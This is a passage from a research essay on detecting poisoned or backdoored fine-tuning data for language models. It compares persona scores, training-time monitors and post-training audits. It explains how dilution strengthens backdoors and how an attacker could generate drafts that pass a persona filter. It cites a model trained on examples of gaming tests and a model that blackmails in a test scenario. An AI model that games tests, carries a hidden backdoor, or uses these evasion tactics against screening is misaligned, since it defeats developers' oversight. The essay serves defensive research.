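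Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the model can attribute the trait to either, and it mostly attributes it to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule that out. The predicted strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *qn*꜀))

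where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples with *q* = 1 gives 0.76, close to what happened. With *q* = 0, clean data makes no difference, and in the German experiment, replacing the clean sequences with general instructions did bring the rate back to 0%.

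The effect also occurs outside number sequences. A model trained on 600 prompts from Michael, answered with archaic bird names, took on a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 modern bird names for other users raised this to 71.9%. A more worrying case used examples of a model gaming its tests under a system prompt that asked it to. Trained on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, against 4.3% for the untrained model. With 80% clean examples of similar tasks mixed in, this rose to 15.7%.

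This is a problem for screening by a dataset's average score. Clarke and colleagues measured what the models learned, not how the data projected, but diluting the poison lowers the average excess by the same factor whatever the projections are. In the German experiment, the poison makes up all of the first file and 1/21 of the second, so however much higher a poisoned example scores than a clean one, the average excess is 21 times smaller in the second file. A developer who ranked the two files by average score would rank the first, harmless file as more dangerous.

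Adding clean data doesn't change an individual example's score, so dilution would not hide poisoned examples from a filter that could recognise them. But the same example can teach a model almost nothing in one file and plant a backdoor in another, and its score would be the same in both. The developer would also have to think of the right trait to screen for, and few would check a list of bird names for a nineteenth-century persona.

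The demonstrations are limited to a small digit classifier and two small language models, with poison that the researchers constructed. The German effect vanished in all nine settings where they removed the names. The failure therefore needs both a feature that marks the poisoned examples and clean data similar enough to provide a contrast. An attacker could add such a feature, and a developer who combines several sources of the same kind of data would unintentionally supply the contrast.

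In a milder example, Nadaf kept the total amount of bad data fixed and spread it across four domains. This raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by more than the sum of the effects of training on each domain separately. The excess was about a tenth of the total change, and it disappeared under a stricter version of the measure that also counted aligned answers. A judge model rated 26.9% of answers misaligned after training on the four domains together and an average of 15.4% after training on one, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

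## The argument from the backdoor precedent, premise by premise

A developer who screens training data by its hidden representations relies on four premises:

1. Data that changes a model leaves a trace in hidden representations.
2. The trace lies along the direction that the developer reads.
3. The trace is large enough to mark single examples.
4. Whoever made the data did not shape it against the detector.

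If any of the four premises is false, a filter will miss bad examples, even if it did well in tests where all four held. A developer who only wants to accept or reject a whole file doesn't need the third. The older detectors' results don't transfer directly to persona scoring, because it measures the model before fine-tuning and along a direction the developer chose.

### Whether the data leaves a trace

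Networks trained on poisoned data carry a trace of it. Even the adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues left a difference that a classifier with the true labels could find. But training produced that trace. The 2018 methods failed on raw pixels, and spectral signatures usually failed on the pretrained network that Saha and colleagues had mostly frozen.

Persona scoring is in much the same position as that frozen network. The model has not yet trained on the suspect data, so nothing has amplified the signal, and the argument must assume that the model already represents the harmful examples differently. That assumption would fail for a one-pixel trigger, since nothing in ordinary training teaches a classifier to represent one odd pixel differently.

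Text is often easier to screen than images because the harm is often in the response itself. A reply that recommends a hitman is malicious whether or not a trigger comes before it, whereas the harm in an image backdoor lies in a wrong label, which has no content of its own. A language model has also read a great deal about malice before fine-tuning, and Nadaf found the relevant persona subspace in a model that had seen no harmful fine-tuning data. The missing amplification therefore probably weakens detection only slightly for openly harmful responses, but it may remove nearly all of the signal for number sequences or short factual answers.

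Scoring the data before fine-tuning also has advantages. The adaptive attacks on image classifiers changed the representations that the network learned and the defender then searched. Fine-tuning data can't change the representations used for persona scores, because the scoring comes first. The developer also doesn't need class labels or mostly clean data.

These advantages depend on a sound starting model. Developers often fine-tune a model that someone else trained, and if its earlier training data was bad, the model's own responses are a poor baseline. For example, a model that already flatters its users will write flattering responses to the prompts, so flattering training data will have a projection difference near zero.

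### Whether the trace lies along the direction being read

Ordinary variation within a class often caused spectral signatures to use the wrong direction. The developer fixes a persona direction beforehand, so this variation can't change it. The question is then whether fine-tuning moves a model along such directions at all.

Blank and colleagues give the best evidence that it does. They studied subliminal learning with a "teacher" model, instructed for example to love cats, and a "student" copy fine-tuned on number sequences that the teacher generated. They computed two vectors. The teacher vector is the average change in activations that the instruction causes at the point where the reply begins. Researchers compute persona directions in a very similar way. The student vector is the average change in activations that fine-tuning causes when no instruction is present.

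The student and teacher vectors became steadily more alike during training. The vector of a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the teacher vector. Adding the student vector to the original model made it name cats more often. Resetting the trained student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the effect. The researchers got the same result with code and paraphrased text in place of numbers, and with a teacher that had acquired its preference through fine-tuning.

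They could also predict which traits would pass from teacher to student. For 16 animals, they measured how far the teacher vector could push the original model towards naming the animal, then trained a student for each. Steering and transfer had a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not steer the model at all, and none of those preferences transferred. A developer could use the same test to find out which persona directions are worth screening for, since data is unlikely to teach a model a direction that can't steer it.

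This evidence supports the premise for trained models, but it is much less useful to a developer screening data. Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, which correspond to no trait, and the students learned those too. A student learns whichever vector its teacher had, so scoring a cat-loving teacher's data for malice uses the wrong direction.

Whether a student picks up the preference also depends on the training method. Students trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight, picked it up, while those trained with plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without doing so. LoRA produced the preference in all three models, but full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, produced it in none of them. A persona score depends only on the data and the original model, so it stays the same across these training methods and can't correctly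 predict every outcome.

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch directly. They added a known vector to a teacher's activations, had the teacher write number sequences, and trained a student whose only trainable part was a vector of its own, so that they could compare the two vectors. The student's first training step had low similarity to the teacher's vector, and this hardly improved when they replaced the sampled numbers with the teacher's full next-token probabilities.

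They explain this with the Fisher matrix *F*, which measures how much a small change in each direction of activation space alters the model's predictions on the number sequences. If the teacher's vector is Δ, the first step points along *F*Δ. Suppose Δ is the rudeness direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, and the model's predictions about numbers are ten times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second. Then *F*Δ is (6, 0.8), whose cosine similarity with Δ is 0.70. With thousands of dimensions, the similarity can be much lower.

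Later steps gradually undo the distortion. With the teacher's full probabilities, 500 sequences let the student recover Δ almost exactly after thousands of steps. With sampled tokens, as in a real dataset, recovery stayed well below that even with tens of thousands of sequences. The experiment is artificial, because nobody fine-tunes a model by training one vector. Still, it suggests that the trace in a finished model lies closer to the trait's direction than the data's initial push does, and a persona score uses only the starting model.

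The projection difference should tend to have the right sign. In the derivation by Kowal and colleagues, the score approximates the push from the data, projected onto the persona direction **v**. If the data comes from a teacher steered along **v**, that projection is proportional to **v**ᵀ*F***v**, which is never negative. But its size depends on *F*, which varies with the task, so the same hidden trait could give a clear score in a file of stories and a negligible one in a file of arithmetic.

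### Traits that nobody named

Having to name traits in advance is a serious weakness against attackers, because a list that includes evil and sycophancy probably won't include fondness for a particular politician.

Newer methods try to remove the limitation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes one in *Predictive data debugging*. The method forecasts what a model will learn from preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with one marked as better, and identifies the clusters of examples responsible. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, says the pipeline found changes in its data that few researchers would have tested for. One cluster consisted of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Training on it made OLMo more willing to write such stories, a behaviour nobody had defined beforehand.

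The pond stories are odd enough that a person who sees the cluster understands it at once. A cluster of short, correct answers that carry a hidden attitude would look like ordinary data. Sorting data by concept can therefore replace the list of traits, but only if the harmful examples share a recognisable concept.

### Whether single examples stand out

Image detectors could pick out individual pictures because training had amplified the trigger in each one. A persona score depends on whatever difference a single response already shows. *Correct, Don't Delete* reports that such a score had an AUC of 0.615 on bad medical advice, which is too weak for a filter.

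The approximations used by Chen, Ding and colleagues lead to a rough estimate of how much one example can reveal. Suppose the data comes from a teacher steered slightly along a direction, and *k* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, a standard measure of how far the teacher's predictions differ from the original model's. The push along that direction is then *kn* times a constant for an example of *n* tokens, while the random variation grows only with the square root of *n*. If we treat the tokens as independent, the best possible score separates steered examples from ordinary ones with

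AUC = Φ(√(*kn*))

where Φ has the same meaning as before. Take a sequence of 30 tokens with *k* = 0.001, so that the steering barely changes what the teacher writes. The AUC is Φ(0.17), or about 0.57. For a reply of 100 tokens that the steering changes much more, with *k* = 0.05, it is Φ(2.24), or about 0.99.

These values of *k* are illustrative, and the formula holds only for small shifts. Where it holds, it limits every detector that reads the tokens, even one that knows the teacher's exact direction. A persona direction built from a guess at the trait can only do worse. The formula also agrees with the earlier finding that averages reveal more than single examples. At *k* = 0.001, about 4,500 tokens, or 150 such sequences, are enough for a difference of three standard errors.

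The informed judge in Draganov and colleagues' experiments may have caught so few poisoned rows partly because the attitude was spread so thinly that hardly any row showed it. The judge read only the text, not the teacher's probabilities, so other explanations are possible.

A filter that finds only some of the poison can also backfire. Clarke and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the archaic bird name data, and in both language models the nineteenth-century persona was strongest at intermediate shares. Suppose a file has 4,500 poisoned examples and 500 clean ones of the same task. With the constants used earlier, their formula predicts a backdoor strength of 0.25. A filter that deletes 2,000 of the poisoned examples lowers this only to 0.23. If the developer then adds 2,000 clean examples to restore the file to its original size, the predicted strength rises to 0.46.

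The constants are illustrative, and the prediction holds only if some feature marks the poisoned examples. When general instruction data replaced the modern bird names, the persona appeared in at most 0.5% of answers to Michael. So a developer who adds data to a filtered file would do better to use data of a different kind. When no feature marks the bad examples, replacing bad answers with good ones has worked well, as with the medical advice.

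### Data written to pass the detector

Nobody appears to have published a test of training data optimised against a persona score, so we can only reason about what an attacker could do. The research on image backdoors gives reason not to treat this gap as evidence of robustness, since activation clustering also looked hard to evade until Qi and colleagues tried to evade it.

Attackers of image classifiers couldn't compute the exact representations that the defender would examine, because those depended on training that had not yet happened. When a developer scores data with an open-weight model before training, an attacker can download the same model, compute the same projections, and check each example before submitting it.

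In the simplest attack, the attacker has a model write several versions of each poisoned response, scores them, and submits one that passes. Suppose poisoned drafts score on average 2 standard deviations above good responses, and the developer's threshold flags 5% of good responses. About 36% of the poisoned drafts then pass, so the attacker needs about three drafts per example. With an excellent detector, which scores poisoned drafts 4 standard deviations above good responses, about 0.9% pass and the attacker needs about 110 drafts per example. Scoring the 110,000 drafts needed for 1,000 poisoned examples would take less than two hours at the speed Kowal and colleagues measured for plain projection.

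The attack works only if the drafts that pass still teach the trait. If a low score means that an example teaches little, the attacker ends up with 1,000 harmless responses, and the filter has worked. The retraining experiments partly support that assumption, since removing high-scoring examples weakened the trait. But the wrong maths solutions can score low and still make a model worse. An attacker only has to find more data like this, and can check it by fine-tuning a copy of the model and testing it.

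An attacker also has more room against a persona score than against SPECTRE, which looks for unusual variation in many directions at once. A persona score measures only one direction among thousands, or one for each trait on a list, so an example can differ from good data in any other way without affecting the score.

A developer could keep parts of the method secret. The score depends heavily on the prompts that produced the direction, so an attacker who guessed the wrong ones would be optimising against a different score. But secrecy gives little protection to a developer who uses the published procedure with its usual prompts, because the attacker can run the same procedure.

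Keeping the model private should help more. Customers of a fine-tuning service for a closed model can't read its activations, so they would have to use an open model instead. Blank and colleagues found that directions from OLMo made number sequences written by Qwen harder to predict and did not help predict its ordinary text. This suggests that open models are poor stand-ins, although the experiment measured prediction, not persona scores. The provider of a closed model is better placed to use persona scoring than the many developers who fine-tune open ones.

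### When nobody is attacking

One reply is that most bad fine-tuning data has no adversary behind it. A company that fine-tunes a model on its old customer-service chats may worry about rude messages, but the staff who wrote them weren't trying to evade a persona direction. If so, the fourth premise holds automatically, and the record of adaptive attacks is irrelevant.

The reply is right about a large share of cases, but it doesn't refute the other premises, and the evidence on ordinary data is mixed. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Dohun Lee and colleagues had little success filtering OLMo data in which nobody had planted anything. Their methods included classifiers trained on activations and a language model that read each document. One hypothesis, according to *Correct, Don't Delete*, is that the fine-tuning data only brings out behaviours the model had already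 learned, in which case no particular document is responsible for them.

Josh Engels and Neel Nanda studied another cause in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. They looked at negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario in a version of Google's Gemini whose only fine-tuning was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. They traced the last two traits largely to the model that had written the training responses. In preliminary results that *Correct, Don't Delete* summarises, dropping a small set of implicated prompts had almost no effect, but replacing the responses to those prompts with a different model's removed two of the three traits.

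That resembles unintended subliminal learning. Every response from the first teacher presumably carried a little of its character, so the rest still passed it on after a few were removed. A filter that judges examples one at a time fails here for the same reason it fails on number sequences. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, so such accidents are likely to be common.

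Other accidents are easier to trace. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined the preference training of OLMo 2 7B, during which the model began to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. A probe identified the examples responsible, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour. It probably helped that the behaviour was specific and visible in the examples themselves, and that preference data pairs each preferred response with a rejected one, which provides the kind of baseline that the projection difference has to construct.

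A developer can also create selection pressure by accident. Suppose a company generates synthetic training data, scores it, and has the model rewrite every flagged response until it passes. This is the same procedure as the attack with many drafts, and any problems left in the data are ones the score doesn't detect. Discarding flagged prompts, or keeping a second check that never influences the rewriting, would avoid most of the problem.

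### Checks during training

If a persona score loses the amplification that training provides, a developer can recover that amplification by examining the model during or after fine-tuning. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built such a check from seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They extracted a direction for each trait from the original model by contrasting prompts.

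Every ten training steps, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through the model, averages the activations at the last token of each prompt, and measures how far the average has moved along each of the seven directions since training began. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. The researchers fitted it on runs with four datasets, then tested it on three other datasets across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 counted as dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their answers were misaligned.

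| What the check uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along all seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along an "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Movement along the main axis of the seven | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The "evil" direction missed few dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged a quarter of the safe ones. This is the nearest thing to a test of a persona direction on models instead of data, and it suggests that one trait is too coarse. For example, two Llama runs had moved almost equally far along the main axis, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The two runs did differ on the full set of seven numbers.

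Nghiem and colleagues also checked that the choice of traits mattered. With seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with seven random ones it missed 43.9%. In another control, they fine-tuned models on dangerous sports advice and on safe answers to the same prompts. The safe data moved some models most of the distance that the dangerous data did, but the monitor missed only 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

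All five false alarms in the main test came from runs that later became dangerous, so in practice they were early warnings. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 12 test runs that stayed safe throughout, but with so few runs, that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 22%. The monitor also gives little advance notice. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the model became misaligned in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. Its main use is to signal when a developer should run a proper behavioural test.

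The monitor's accuracy falls when conditions change. It missed about 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints when models were trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. Without refitting, it missed every dangerous checkpoint on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and refitting on that model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. Refitting requires labelled runs, some of them dangerous, so the developer has to train misaligned models on purpose first.

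### An audit after training

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes an audit that needs no labelled examples of harm. The auditor runs 10 to 30 prompts from the relevant domain through the original model and the fine-tuned one, then takes the difference between their hidden representations at the last token. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model breaks this difference into features, and the auditor discards those that mostly reflect writing style. The score is the squared length of what remains. The auditor compares it with the scores of models fine-tuned on clean data.

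Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into good medical data and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on the mixture. The audit separated contaminated from clean models with an AUC of 1.000 at every contamination rate from 1% to 20%. A comparison method that exaggerates the difference between the two models' outputs detected no contamination below 7.5%. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUC of about 0.5, so the score was not responding to fine-tuning in general.

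These results are impressive, but narrower than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports perfect detection at 1% contamination across four architectures, but the 1% result comes from the small Qwen model alone. At 5%, three of the four models reached at least 0.95, and SmolLM2 reached about 0.82. The stated false-positive rate, below 2.5%, was calculated rather than measured, by setting the alarm two standard deviations above the clean average and assuming a normal distribution.

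In the formula Parekh uses to predict the method's limits, the score rises in proportion to the contamination. But in the experiments, contaminated and clean models were 3.28 standard deviations apart at 1% contamination and 3.67 at 20%, so twenty times as much harmful data widened the gap by only about 12%. The score may saturate at very low contamination, or it may partly reflect some other difference between the contaminated and clean runs.

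The audit has been tested against some attacks, while persona scores have not. Rewriting the harmful answers in careful clinical language did not reduce the AUC at all, and adding noise to the weight updates reduced it only to about 0.95. Fine-tuning with a small LoRA add-on of rank 4 lowered it further, to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh argues that this attack is self-defeating because such a small change to the weights can't hold much harm. The model in *Correct, Don't Delete* is a counterexample, since its add-on had rank 1 and sat in a single layer, yet the model gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. Half of its training data was bad, far more than a careful attacker would use, but the add-on clearly had room for the behaviour. LoRA is also the ordinary way to fine-tune, so many developers would weaken the audit without meaning to.

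Neither check has been tested on a model with a hidden trigger. The seven-trait monitor uses neutral prompts and the audit uses ordinary questions from the domain, so a backdoored model may process all of them normally. Nghiem and colleagues exclude deliberately hidden backdoors from their claims. Their error rates also treat results on the standard misalignment questions as ground truth, but Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can pass those questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. A monitor that matches those results 98% of the time would probably miss such a model too.

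Both checks judge a whole model and do not identify the examples that made it bad, but repair may not require finding them. *Correct, Don't Delete* continued training its misaligned model for 107 steps on different kinds of data. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 28.5% to 2.4% after training on corrected versions of the bad answers, to 2.5% after training on correct answers to other medical questions, and to 14.9% after training on general chat. A developer who knows only that the medical data was bad could therefore remove most of the measured misalignment without identifying any of the bad examples. The experiment did not check whether the repaired models still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the original bad advice.
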